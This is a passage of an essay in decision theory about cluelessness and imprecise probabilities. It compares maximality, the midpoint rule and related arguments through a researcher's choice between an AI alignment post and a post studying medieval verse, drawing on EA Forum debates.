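An example from an Ask Me Anything thread on the EA Forum closely resembles the researcher's choice. Jane is deciding whether to join the AI safety team at DeepMind. She is confident that speeding up AI development would be bad, but her probability that taking the job would speed it up, rather than slow it down, ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

Suppose a slowdown is worth 10 units and a speed-up −10. The expected value of the job then ranges from −2 to +2. The person who gave the example applied a liberal rule, which lets Jane choose any action that is best on at least one of her functions, so she may take the job or turn it down. Maximality gives the same result, as it always does when there are only two options. The person worried that nearly every serious option would be permissible for someone who cares about the long run and has imprecise probabilities.

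Carl Shulman, who has written widely on effective altruism and AI, replied that the interval was suspiciously convenient, because it is centred exactly on one half and so averaging over it gives an expected value of zero. If it ran from 0.35 to 0.6, the expected value would run from −2 to +3, and the midpoint rule would favour the job to the degree 0.2. Shulman also rejected imprecise probabilities in general, because people who round off their probabilities make worse predictions. Rounding does the most harm when a question has several parts, since a forecaster can have a little information about each.

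DiGiovanni draws the opposite conclusion from questions with several parts. Even if a person's probability for each part is only moderately imprecise, the expected value of an action that depends on all of them may be severely imprecise. Jane may know something about each step from her job to the pace of AI and still have a range of expected values that includes zero once she combines them. Neither side showed whether the information or the imprecision matters more for a job like Jane's.

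### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen uses maximality to compare the Make-A-Wish Foundation with the Against Malaria Foundation. Granting an average wish costs about $7,500. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity needed between $757 and $3,197 to do as much good as preventing a young child's death. If only these effects mattered, giving to the malaria charity would clearly be better.

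But, as in Greaves's bednet example, saving children may change the size of the population. Studies disagree about how much lower birth rates offset the lives saved, and any change in population could slightly alter the chance of human extinction. Nick Bostrom calculated that reducing that chance by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth far more, in expectation, than billions of lives. Mogensen concludes that, on any reasonable probability function, long-term effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two charities.

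Mogensen argues that our evidence about those effects is so poor that the set of allowed functions should include at least one that favours Make-A-Wish. Someone who follows maximality and cares only about the impartial good will then not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

Mogensen admits that this can't be proved. Nobody has a good theory of which functions a given body of evidence allows, so the argument relies on the intuition that our uncertainty is deep enough, and Mogensen puts the burden of proof on those who deny it. The paper extends the argument, more tentatively, to efforts to prevent AI from causing extinction. The intended results are too distant for anyone to observe, so people have to rely on intuitive guesses. Mogensen expects that maximality won't require anyone to prefer these efforts, but calls for further study.

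The case for maximality rests mostly on comparing it with other rules for imprecise probabilities. Mogensen quotes Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who say that maximality "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". The liberal rule also avoids contriving a preference when there are two options, but it is stricter when there are three. Suppose the alignment post is worth 10 and the verse post 0 on one function, these values are reversed on another, and a third job is worth 4 on both. The liberal rule forbids the third job because it is never the best. Maximality permits it because no other job beats it on both functions, so people who reasonably want to avoid a gamble with unknown odds can choose it.

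Another rival rule, Γ-maximin, compares actions by their lowest expected values. In the original example, it favours the verse post because 0 is better than −2. It would do so even if the alignment post's highest expected value were a million. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, and infers that we should avoid conclusions inconsistent with it. This inference is questionable because, if the precise rule is also too plausible to rule out, then by the same principle we should avoid concluding that the two charities are incomparable, and the principle doesn't favor maximality over the precise rule. Relatedly, Jim Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, points out that Mogensen doesn't directly argue that maximality is better than trusting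 one's intuitions about what does the most good, which is what most people do. Mogensen, who is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are right, seems to trust such intuitions too.

### One function's veto

Under maximality, a single function can block a preference that all the others support. If the alignment post's expected value ran from −0.01 to 1,000, maximality would still give no ranking. Lewis calls this standard "radically anti-majoritarian". In a starker case from the competition entry, a group of beings will suffer torture for life unless someone acts. Maximality permits doing nothing, because the action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it.

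A tiny piece of evidence could also move the range to between 0.01 and 1,000. The researcher would then go from no ranking to a strict preference, though much stronger evidence might earlier have made no difference. Looking slightly further ahead can cause a similar jump. Suppose the alignment post is worth between 0.5 and 2 over the next ten years, and each further decade widens the range by 0.2 at each end. After two more decades the range is 0.1 to 2.4, and the post is better under maximality. After three it is −0.1 to 2.6, and there is no ranking. On the midpoint rule, the degree of betterness falls from 1 to 0.93 after the third decade, and to about 0.12 after fifty.

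One commenter on the entry replied that the complaint counts the functions like votes. Each function is only one admissible way of filling in what the evidence leaves open. The set doesn't show how many functions are on each side or how much weight they deserve, and a function that was less plausible than another shouldn't have been included.

The reply is right that counting functions is harder than it sounds. In the original example, half of the allowed values of *h* are below 1.75. But if we describe the same possibilities by 1/*h*, values of *h* below 1.75 take up about 86% of the range. So whether "most of the functions favour the post" is true may depend on how we measure the harm.

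The commenter's picture still seems too simple. Lewis observes that someone who thinks the chance of rain could be 5% or 70% usually has at least a rough sense of which is more reasonable. The entry likewise argues that people who can tell plausible functions from implausible ones probably don't sort them into just two groups. The boundary of the set is vague, and the most doubtful members, which lie near it, often determine what maximality permits.

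If the functions had precise weights, we could average them into a single function and return to the precise rule. DiGiovanni doubts that the weights are any less arbitrary than the original probabilities, since intuitions about them will again conflict. That is a good reason to reject precise weights, but it doesn't show that a function the researcher finds barely credible should count as much as one they find natural.

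Lewis also worries that evidence might never end the disagreement. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and the set includes a function that starts as if the coin had already landed tails 1,000 times in a row. After 100 heads, that function still puts the chance of heads on the next toss at only about 9%. If the set includes functions that update arbitrarily slowly, no number of tosses will narrow the range. Excluding the slowest functions would solve this, but a defender of maximality would need a principled way to do it. Good evidence about the alignment post is much scarcer than coin tosses, so even functions that are only somewhat slow to update could keep the range on both sides of zero for decades.

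### The midpoint rule's own problems

The graded view avoids both the veto and the sudden jump, and it gives some weight to a small, certain benefit. The entry defends the midpoint on the grounds that it favors neither end of the range and minimizes the largest possible error.

But the result depends on whether we take the midpoint of the final range or the midpoints of the inputs. In the fourth row of the table, the midpoint of the final range is 0.8. The midpoints of the inputs are 1.25 for the net reduction in risk and 0.4 for the value of preventing a unit, and their product is 0.5. Now suppose the alignment post also causes a known loss of 0.6. Subtracting this from 0.8 gives +0.2, which favours the alignment post, but subtracting it from 0.5 gives −0.1, which favours the verse post. DiGiovanni uses this kind of discrepancy to argue that midpoints are no less arbitrary than best guesses.

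A more serious problem arises when both actions have uncertain values. The entry then takes the midpoint of each action's range, subtracts one from the other, and divides by half the combined width of the ranges. If one action is better on every function, the rule chooses it outright. A judge in the competition objected that adding the same background to both actions can reverse their ranking under this rule. The entry's author gave an example with four functions.

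| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Background Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

Suppose an election will have effects that neither the alignment post nor the verse post influences. The alignment post is better to the degree 0.5 when the researcher ignores the election, and the verse post is better to the degree 0.5 when the researcher includes it. The researcher's preference would therefore reverse, although the difference between the posts is the same on every function.

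The author answered that this may be a disagreement about what the comparison should depend on. If it should depend on the range of expected totals, the background belongs in the comparison because it changes that range. The author also pointed out that a reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking. Someone choosing a career would still have to settle how good everything else in the universe is before comparing two jobs, even though it is the same whichever job they take.

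We could avoid the reversal by taking the midpoint of the differences. In the table, A minus B is 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the midpoint is 0 with or without the election. But this method can produce circular preferences. Suppose A is worth 1, 1 and −2 on three functions, B is worth −1, 2 and −1, and C is worth 0 on all three. A minus B is then 2, −1 and −1. The midpoint is 0.5, so A ranks above B. By the same method, B ranks above C, and C ranks above A.

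DiGiovanni found the criticism of maximality somewhat persuasive but worried that, on the graded view, the ends of the range may be too vague for anyone to say which is further from zero. Suppose the lower end could be anywhere from −4 to −2 and the upper end from 3 to 4. The midpoint could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so the researcher would still not know which post to favour. The author accepted that this can happen but expected it to happen less often than disagreement under maximality, especially when comparing a very promising strategy with a very unpromising one. Verse research is not especially unpromising in this sense, so this defence helps less with the researcher's choice.

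The graded view covers many rules, and the entry doesn't claim that the midpoint rule is the best one, so the objections to that rule don't refute the view. But until someone proposes a version without these problems, the researcher can't use the view to get a defensible ranking.

### Money pumps

Preferences that run in a circle are a standard sign of irrationality. Gustafsson (2022) explains why with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by their own standards. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They start with A, trade it for C, and trade C for B. They then pay a small sum to trade B for A, which leaves them with what they started with and less money. Gustafsson argues that one can use money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent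 between them.

Maximality violates completeness. Suppose the researcher has the alignment post with a sure benefit of 0.1. Maximality permits them to swap it for the verse post, and then to swap the verse post for the alignment post without the benefit. The researcher ends up with an option that is worse on every function than the one they started with.

The person with circular preferences had a reason to make every trade, though, while the researcher was only permitted to make each one. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls a series of trades a forcing money pump if a person's own preferences compel them to complete it. It proves that people with incomplete preferences are immune to all such pumps if they follow a strengthened form of maximality. DiGiovanni similarly replies that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid plans that are worse on every function without ever acting against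 their preferences.

One way to do this is to apply maximality to whole plans. In Elga's case, accepting both bets is $5 better than refusing both on every function, so maximality rules out refusing both. The researcher can also rule out any plan that ends with the alignment post minus its benefit, if the researcher could have kept the benefit. It would not be enough to refuse every trade that isn't strictly better, because the researcher would then refuse to swap the plain alignment post for the verse post even when someone was about to offer the alignment post with the benefit in exchange for the verse post.

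A drawback of planning is that someone who has already turned down bet A must now accept bet B, which they could otherwise refuse, because of a $5 gain they can no longer get. Mogensen notes that anyone who allows each refusal but calls it irrational to refuse both bets must deny that a sequence of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. This commitment is odd, but it seems less bad than losing money for certain, and it doesn't require the researcher to invent a precise probability.

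### Deferring to someone who knows more

Another objection concerns what people should do when they know how a better-informed version of themselves would see the choice. It comes from a puzzle Caspar Hare published in 2010 about prizes a person can't rank. To adapt it to the two posts, suppose each offer is in a sealed envelope, and a fair coin decided which one went on the left. Someone then adds a sure benefit of 0.1 to the post in the left envelope.

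The left envelope looks better, since each post is equally likely to be in either envelope and only the left one comes with the benefit. Maximality also favours the left envelope, because it is better by 0.1 on every function. But the left envelope's advantage ranges from −1.9 to 3.6 if it contains the alignment post, and from −3.4 to 2.1 if it contains the verse post. The researcher therefore knows in advance that they won't be able to rank the envelopes once they see which post is where. If they should defer to what they would think after looking, they shouldn't prefer the left envelope now.

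Philosophers who accept incomplete preferences disagree about which judgement to give up. Hare takes the option with the extra benefit, as do Francis and Gustafsson (2025) in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Others defer to the preferences they would have after opening the envelopes. People with complete preferences don't face the dilemma, because once they open the envelopes they will either prefer one post or be indifferent, and a benefit of 0.1 breaks any tie.

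*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses a related puzzle to argue against incomparability. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life improves slightly. Two people face two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides which of them becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both become artists with slightly improved lives if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails.

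The second lottery is better for each person, because each has the same chance of each career but might get the improved version. Yet none of its possible results is better than any possible result of the first lottery, because one artist and one banker can't be ranked against two artists or two bankers. So if incomparable lives exist, we must give up one of two attractive principles. One is that a lottery that is better for everyone is better overall. The other, which Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance, is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's.

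The authors find incomparability doubtful, but say that its defenders should probably reject Negative Dominance. Rejecting it is especially natural for people who treat incomparability as disagreement between several complete rankings, as in maximality. The second lottery is better on every such ranking, so someone who follows maximality can prefer it, but then has to give up deference as well.

These puzzles bear only indirectly on DiGiovanni's argument, because they are about values that can't be ranked and the argument is about ignorance of consequences. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* notes that DiGiovanni's summary lists the objection from deference among those the sequence doesn't directly address. The same essay describes DiGiovanni's normative premise as a claim about what a better-informed evaluator would conclude. If that is right, the envelopes are a problem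 for the premise, because the researcher can reasonably prefer the left one while knowing that an evaluator who had looked inside would rank neither above the other. If the evaluator is instead an idealised self who has the researcher's evidence and only reasons better, as Clifton describes it, the problem goes away, because reasoning alone won't reveal what is in an envelope.

### What each rule supports

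In the original example, only the precise rule supports the plain claim that the alignment post is c-preferable. To use that rule, the researcher has to rely on 2.5 and 1.75 while admitting that the evidence supports 2.2 and 2.3 equally well. An orthodox Bayesian will willingly do this. DiGiovanni wouldn't accept the result as a justification, because a preference that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers gives the researcher no reason to expect that their idealised self would agree.

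The midpoint rule supports a weaker claim, that the post is c-better to the degree 0.27. That might justify taking the post when nothing else distinguishes the two options, but it would hardly justify giving up one's life's work. The researcher would also have to accept either that an irrelevant election can reverse the ranking or that their preferences may be circular.

Maximality supports the claim only if the range excludes zero, so the researcher would need better evidence about several things at once. Suppose they could show that the work reduces the risk by between 0.5 and 2 units on balance, that preventing a unit is worth between 0.5 and 1, and that the verse post is worth between −0.2 and 0.2. The difference in value between the posts would then range from 0.05 to 2.2, and the alignment post would be c-preferable without the researcher having to choose a best guess arbitrarily.

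## Test the arguments that the answer is obvious

Someone could reject the argument for cluelessness without doing any of this arithmetic. If they are more certain that alignment research is better than the study of medieval verse than they are that every premise of the argument is true, they can conclude that a premise is false without knowing which one. Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had two hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to prove he didn't.

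The reasoning is valid. Suppose a person is 90% confident that some c-preferences are justified. DiGiovanni's three premises together imply that none are, so the person can be at most 10% confident that all three are true. Their doubts about the individual premises must then add up to at least 90 percentage points, so they must give at least one premise a probability of 70% or less. But the initial 90% confidence still needs to be justified.

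### Mogensen and Chappell

Mogensen reasons this way about the argument that maximality doesn't rank the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-A-Wish Foundation. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, Mogensen describes "a philosophical argument we don't immediately know how to refute" and infers that one of its premises must be false. DiGiovanni also has the intuition that the malaria charity is better, even in the impartial sense, but gives that intuition very little weight.

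Richard Chappell applies the same reasoning to DiGiovanni's argument, which *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares to radical scepticism. Nobody can logically force a sceptic to accept that the past existed. Chappell concludes that we should ask whether the sceptic has persuaded us rather than whether we can persuade the sceptic. Chappell is less confident that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true than that starting a nuclear war would be impartially worse in prospect than not starting one.

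If Chappell is right about nuclear war, some c-preferences are justified. But the researcher needs to be just as certain about the two posts, and far fewer people are. In the discussion Tremlett hosted, Ben West asked for a version of Chappell's essay defending the trade-offs effective altruists actually make.

Vasco Grilo offered an even starker choice there: torturing one's family and friends before killing oneself, or giving $100 to a charity for farmed shrimp. Hardly anyone could deny that the donation is better. But a reader of Magnus Vinding's competition entry, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), pointed out that we don't need a view about impartial consequences to know that we shouldn't kick puppies. There are more reasons to reject a more appalling action, so our certainty that it is wrong is weaker evidence about its effects on the far future.

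A commenter on Chappell's essay imagined an "Anti-Richard", who agrees with Chappell about which considerations matter but guesses that a nuclear war would be good, for example because the survivors might be more peaceful, or because aliens with better values might settle space if humanity died out. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's guess more than Anti-Richard's, or more than a coin toss. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can identify the better judge, so people have to examine the claims and decide which are more credible, as they do when they expect the future to resemble the past.

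This is a reasonable answer to an imaginary opponent, because we can imagine someone who disagrees with anything, but some of the people who doubt alignment work are real. In 2015, someone told West that a leading AI safety institute was doing more harm than good, and that person belonged to the same movement as the institute's supporters. A researcher who finds the alignment post obviously better has to explain why people like this disagree.

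### DiGiovanni's reply

In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni describes a friend who played a dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but it seemed very intuitive that they should play, so they gave higher probabilities to the winning outcomes. This is backwards, since the odds should justify the decision to play.

DiGiovanni thinks people make a subtler version of this mistake when they treat an intuition about what to choose as a reason to choose it. Judging that one should take the alignment post amounts to judging that one has decisive reasons to take it. If those reasons exist, they justify the choice, and the judgement adds nothing to them. DiGiovanni contrasts this with seeing a table, which may justify believing the table is there without further argument, because the experience isn't a claim about other reasons.

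An intuition might still be evidence that the researcher would find good reasons after more thought. DiGiovanni accepts this in principle, but says it depends on how well experience has trained the intuition. People often have a strong feeling about a problem and soon find the reason behind it, so they get plenty of feedback about reasons that are easy to put into words, but much less about reasons that take years to articulate. When someone has thought hard about a choice and still can't explain their feeling, only the reasons that are slow to articulate are left.

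DiGiovanni couldn't think of many examples of such reasons and asked readers to suggest some. Mathematics may provide examples, since mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. But mathematicians can learn from later proofs which hunches to trust, and nobody has ever had comparable feedback on the total consequences of a career. DiGiovanni would take a good track record seriously if well-designed studies found one, but hasn't seen anyone cite one in support of a verdict.

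### Whether the reply undermines DiGiovanni's own premises

DiGiovanni's premises also rest on intuitions, such as the intuition that choosing 0.57 over 0.6 is arbitrary when the evidence favours neither. DiGiovanni says that such intuitions express how compelling a reason seems and don't predict anything, so it would be a mistake to ask how reliable they are.

This defence works for general principles. "It is arbitrary to give unequal probabilities to symmetrical outcomes" is a reason that someone can examine and accept or reject, and it doesn't determine what to choose in any particular case. The defence works less well when DiGiovanni applies the principle. In a comment replying to Chappell, DiGiovanni wrote that in nearly any real case the "net balance of reasons" doesn't seem to favour one precise probability over another, even after counting intuitions that are hard to articulate. That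 is also a judgement about where the balance of reasons lies, so it needs support from the reasons themselves if a feeling that the balance favours the alignment post does.

DiGiovanni does give reasons, including biases in which hypotheses occur to people and the movement's history of reversals. But someone still has to judge whether these reasons make the estimates so imprecise that neither post can be ranked above the other. DiGiovanni's summary concedes that disagreement about the empirical premise depends partly on intuitions that are hard to make explicit. Both sides therefore rely on an overall judgement at the last step.

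This helps the defender of alignment work less than it might seem, because DiGiovanni's normative premise requires the person who has the c-preference to justify it. If neither side's overall judgement deserves trust, the defender has no justification for preferring the alignment post, and DiGiovanni has no firm basis for calling the posts incomparable. But the defender's lack of justification is enough to defeat the c-preference under that premise. Chappell would reject this burden of proof on the grounds that we can hold nearly any belief only by using our best judgement. DiGiovanni agrees that some beliefs need no further support, but objects that Chappell is too quick to count judgements about total consequences among them.

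### What an intuition can still support

A feeling that the researcher should take the alignment post doesn't show what kind of reason is behind it, so it could be evidence that the post is preferable all things considered and still leave open whether it is c-preferable.

It is also likely to be better evidence for the broader claim. People learn within days how a friend reacts to a broken promise, and within a few years whether they regret not helping someone who needed it. These experiences give them some feedback about duties and character, but they have had none about effects on the next million years. An intuition trained by ordinary life may therefore predict familiar kinds of good reasons and still provide almost no evidence about total consequences.

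Even this support is limited, because DiGiovanni's criticism applies to any verdict about what to choose. The researcher may look for the familiar reasons and find, for example, that they have made no promise and could do little to protect anyone now alive. The feeling that remains is then weak evidence for either claim.

### Better than chance

A more modest argument grants that intuitions about total consequences are unreliable but says that they are slightly better than chance. Suppose the alignment post makes the world *L* units better than the verse post would, or *L* units worse, and that the researcher's feeling is right with probability *p*. The expected gain from following it is

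*p* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *L* = (2*p* − 1) × *L*.

If *L* is a million units and *p* is 0.501, the gain is 2,000 units, so on this argument a feeling barely better than a coin toss is enough to settle the choice.

In a summary, DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that such feelings track the truth. Success at near-term forecasting gives them weak indirect support, but they may also track other things, such as which hypotheses happen to come to mind. Explicit models of the consequences deserve some weight too, and DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how to weigh all this. In the formula, if the evidence allows any *p* from 0.499 to 0.501, the expected gain runs from −2,000 to +2,000 units. Higher stakes widen this range, but it still extends below zero.

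Random errors weaken a signal without reversing it. If a feeling reflects the truth a tenth of the time and is otherwise no better than a coin toss, *p* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. But an ordinary bias in favour of one's own field is enough to defeat the argument, even if people have no tendency to get things backwards. Suppose that people who like alignment research would feel that it was good whatever its effects were. Their feeling is then right exactly when the research is good, so *p* is the probability that the research is good, which is what the researcher was trying to find out. That probability could easily be below one half.

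The argument would succeed if the researcher could show that *p* is above one half on every reasonable view of the evidence. But nobody can check the feelings directly, so the researcher probably could not show this to the third decimal place.

### Unknown effects that cancel or stay silent

William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares have suggested that unknown effects cancel out in expectation because we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni rejects this because discovering a new effect would break the symmetry between good and bad.

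Chappell's version doesn't require the unknown effects to add up to zero. It divides an action's consequences into visible ones, which people can know something about, and invisible ones, which they can't. If we have no idea what the invisible consequences are, they give us no reason for or against any option, so only the visible ones give us reasons to choose. Saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, even after people are reminded of their ignorance. Chappell adds that a reason to do one thing rather than another must favour the first over the second. Cluelessness applies to both options equally, so it can't be a reason to refuse to save the child.

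The commenter who imagined Anti-Richard saw two ways to read this. Chappell might be claiming that the unknown effects sum to exactly zero, which faces the usual objections to cancellation. Or he might be proposing to set aside the effects people are clueless about, which is a form of bracketing and needs a separate defence.

Chappell also concedes that the argument is less straightforward when people can see considerations on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. For instance, clearing forests for factory farms might reduce the number of insects, but nobody is sure whether this would reduce suffering overall. Chappell calls the expected value in such a case a "judgment call". The alignment post is one of these cases, because the researcher already knows that the work could speed up AI development or give companies false reassurance. At most, Chappell's argument covers the effects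 that nobody has any information about.

Anyone who thinks the unknown effects of the two posts cancel exactly can test that belief by imagining that the visible effects are equally good. A slightly more comfortable chair for one colleague would then make that post better overall, counting all its effects on the future of the world, and anyone who finds this absurd doesn't believe in exact cancellation.

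### Sound rules of thumb

The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen have proposed that people who can't calculate the long-run effects of their actions could use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to compare their options. The researcher might use "work on the biggest danger you can help with", which favours the alignment post.

DiGiovanni objects that a rule of thumb doesn't explain why an action is c-preferable. The researcher also needs a reason to believe that actions which follow the rule tend to have better total consequences. Saying that the rule performs well isn't enough. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that "good performance" offers very little guidance about how to form beliefs and make decisions. Depending on what the phrase means, either a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational, or, unless people make substantive assumptions,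 they pursue a measure unrelated to their ultimate goals. For example, the number of faults a research group finds each year is easy to measure, but it matters to an impartial altruist only if finding more faults makes the future better.

Chappell's principle of Value Correlation would supply the missing link. According to this principle, an action's visible, short-run value positively predicts its long-run value, so actions that look good now are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. Chappell allows many exceptions but regards the principle as common sense, a little like the assumption that the future will resemble the past. It would be strange if most things that are good in the short term turned out to be bad in the long term.

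The commenter replied that Chappell doesn't apply the principle consistently. People currently cause enormous suffering to farmed animals, and this may well outweigh the good they do themselves. If short-run value predicted long-run value and nothing else mattered, this suffering would be a reason to welcome human extinction, which Chappell does not do. The commenter concluded that the correlation is one consideration among many.

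The principle also doesn't clearly favour the alignment post. In the short run, a method for detecting hidden aims might make some products more trustworthy and help some companies sell them sooner, while the verse post gives students several years of good teaching. Defenders of the alignment post mostly value it for preventing a future disaster rather than for its visible effects, and the principle gives no guidance on work whose main benefits are far off and uncertain.

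Matt Wahl defended a rule that does concern visible effects. He compared giving a tenth of his income to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty, with spending it on a nice vacation. Money does more good for someone poor than for Wahl, whose income is probably in the top 5% worldwide, so he judged the donation better on every plausible probability function. He could think of ways the donation might turn out worse, such as a butterfly that he would have stepped on while on vacation surviving and causing a tornado, but they seemed far too unlikely to matter.

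Jim Buhler suggested two effects that seemed more serious. People with more money may buy more meat, which could cause more animal suffering than the money relieves. A slightly larger population might also speed up technological progress and increase the danger from AI. Wahl still thought that such effects were too unlikely, under any plausible probability function, to reverse the verdict. Even if Wahl is right, the result doesn't carry over to the two research posts. Wahl has concluded that impartial altruists should move towards near-term causes, where they can at least tell whether the effects are good or bad.

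### Having to choose anyway

Having to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for either option, as the example of the two job offers that expire on Friday shows. Some people have tried to avoid this problem.

A reader of DiGiovanni's summary suggested a wager in which people act as though cluelessness is false, because they can't tell what they should do if it is true but know as well as they ever did if it is false. Another reader answered that people can do this, but if cluelessness is true, they won't be responding to the right reasons.

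The wager assumes that the possibility of being clueless contributes nothing to the expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher gives a probability of 0.3 to a view on which the alignment post is worth exactly 1 unit more than the verse post, and 0.7 to a view on which the difference could be anything from −2 to 3.5. The combined difference runs from 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.75, so it could be negative or positive. The wager succeeds only if the researcher may leave the second view out of the calculation, which is again a form of bracketing.

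It is also unclear how to act as though cluelessness is false. DiGiovanni points out in the summary that people who reject different premises should do different things. Someone who thinks we should form a best guess about all the consequences has to look for projects that still seem good after taking many strange considerations into account. Someone who thinks the consequences we are clueless about don't count should arguably favour near-term causes. Only the first person has much reason to take the alignment post for its effect on the whole future.

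Grilo argued that any two futures are comparable, so cluelessness never arises, but the argument fails because comparability isn't transitive. Its premises are that moving one electron very slightly surely can't make two otherwise identical worlds incomparable, and that a long enough series of such changes could turn any world into any other. Even if each world in the series is comparable with the next, the first and last may not be comparable. A third job, for example, might be better than both the alignment post and the verse post on every allowed function, while the two posts still can't be ranked against each other.

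### Studying a sign error

In an exchange on the EA Forum about whether safety research could increase suffering, one participant defended the research by imagining two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated board game. One team spends an hour studying the rules and planning, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Neither has any feedback yet, and the first team's plans might be counterproductive, but the participant would still bet on that team because it is trying.

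The participant then gave a real research topic. Many AI systems learn by maximising a number that measures how well they are doing. If a programmer accidentally puts a minus sign in front of it, the system learns to do as badly as possible. OpenAI once made this mistake while training its language model GPT-2. A cosmic ray that flips one bit in a computer's memory could in theory do the same to a far more powerful system. The participant said that a world in which a researcher spends some time thinking about this problem is "clearly better" than one in which nobody does.

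The other participant agreed that unpublished research of this kind is mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes. But they replied that, under deep uncertainty, it doesn't follow that the research is good in expectation. Learning about sign errors had been useful to them and had changed some of their behaviour. But learning about this and similar risks had also made them more clueless about nearly every intervention, because preventing one kind of disaster may make another more likely.

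The board game analogy is good evidence that people who think about sign errors will understand them better than people who don't, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once everyone else can use what they learned. In the game, both teams know what counts as winning, the rules stay the same while they plan, and an hour of study affects nothing except the game. A safety researcher doesn't know exactly which futures count as a win, and published results can change how companies build AI.

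The first participant's better argument was that at least some publications must be helpful on some plausible views and harmless on all the others. If so, they are worth publishing even under maximality. For the rest, researchers could try to remove each publication's specific risks. The participants mostly disagreed about how many publications belong in the harmless group. One thought most technical safety work did, and the other thought almost none of it did. They also used different standards. The first didn't want to give up a project with a clear and specific benefit unless it had an equally clear and specific risk. The second treated a trade-off as unresolved as long as a reasonable person could disagree about it.

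A study of sign errors is a good candidate for the harmless kind of safety research. It describes a fault that no developer wants, and the fix is of little use for building stronger systems. But the study is much narrower than the researcher's five-year post, and a test for hidden aims has more uses. The example is therefore a better argument for choosing some safety projects over others than for choosing safety research over verse.

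### Learning more before deciding

Thinking about a danger is one way of learning, and learning seems the hardest thing to be clueless about. In the discussion hosted by Tremlett, K. Kirdan accepted imprecise probabilities but doubted that they leave people with no justification even for basic learning. Agents with very different goals tend to need the same things, such as knowledge, resources and survival. Kirdan asked why people would never be justified in taking steps to stop being clueless about some choices, if they could in principle do so. Learning works much the same way in many fields, and Kirdan saw no reason why impartial altruism should be an exception.

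DiGiovanni was asked in July 2026 why people are clueless about movements like AI safety, and answered that it is mostly because nobody has developed the relevant theory yet. If so, working on that theory seems like an obvious thing to do.

Kirdan admitted that the issue is less clear than it looks, because new information can make imprecise beliefs less precise, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it, and the evidence allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 for some unrelated claim. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $9 on tails has an expected value of 50 cents. Now a reliable friend says that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. The probability of heads must now equal the probability of the claim, so it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −$7.10 to $8.10. The range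 would be the same if the friend had said that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is false. Under maximality, either answer makes a clearly good bet incomparable with refusing it, and some people with imprecise beliefs would pay not to hear the answer.

DiGiovanni's main objection concerns side effects and doesn't depend on dilation. In a passage that Kirdan quotes, DiGiovanni imagines someone who spends their free time studying which projects might be robust instead of reflecting on virtue ethics. This might change which strategies they think of later and lead them to attempt something worse than they would have done by default. DiGiovanni admits that raising such side effects looks like nitpicking, but thinks this is only because people give too much weight to the consequences they intend.

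DiGiovanni applies the same objection to capacity-building, which means acquiring knowledge, money or allies now to do more good later. Replying to Vinding, DiGiovanni wrote that any real strategy of this kind very plausibly has large off-target effects, which would make it no more robust than more direct efforts. Michael St Jules asked whether DiGiovanni had ever taken a c-preferable action, and gave thinking a bit more about how actions could backfire as a possible example. DiGiovanni answered "no", so the answer applies to that example too.

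Vinding accepts that capacity-building will probably have large off-target effects, but calls it "a big leap" to infer that nobody can justifiably compare it with anything else. Even under maximality, an action could have mostly unintended effects and still have the higher expected value on every function. Vinding also thinks that unawareness favours capacity-building, because much of its value comes from being able to respond to undiscovered considerations. DiGiovanni answers that this ability doesn't help if the off-target effects are much larger.

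The disagreement is partly about the size of these effects. Suppose a month of study would improve the researcher's later choice by 0.5 units on every function. If the side effects of that month are worth between −0.2 and +0.2 units, studying first is better by between 0.3 and 0.7 units and is c-preferable even under maximality. If they are worth between −1 and +1 units, the difference is between −0.5 and 1.5 units, and maximality doesn't rank the two options. Kirdan compares learning with an activity such as resting, so that neither option affects the outside world much. This reduces the difference between their side effects but may not eliminate it, since even a small change in what someone later works on could have large effects on the far future.

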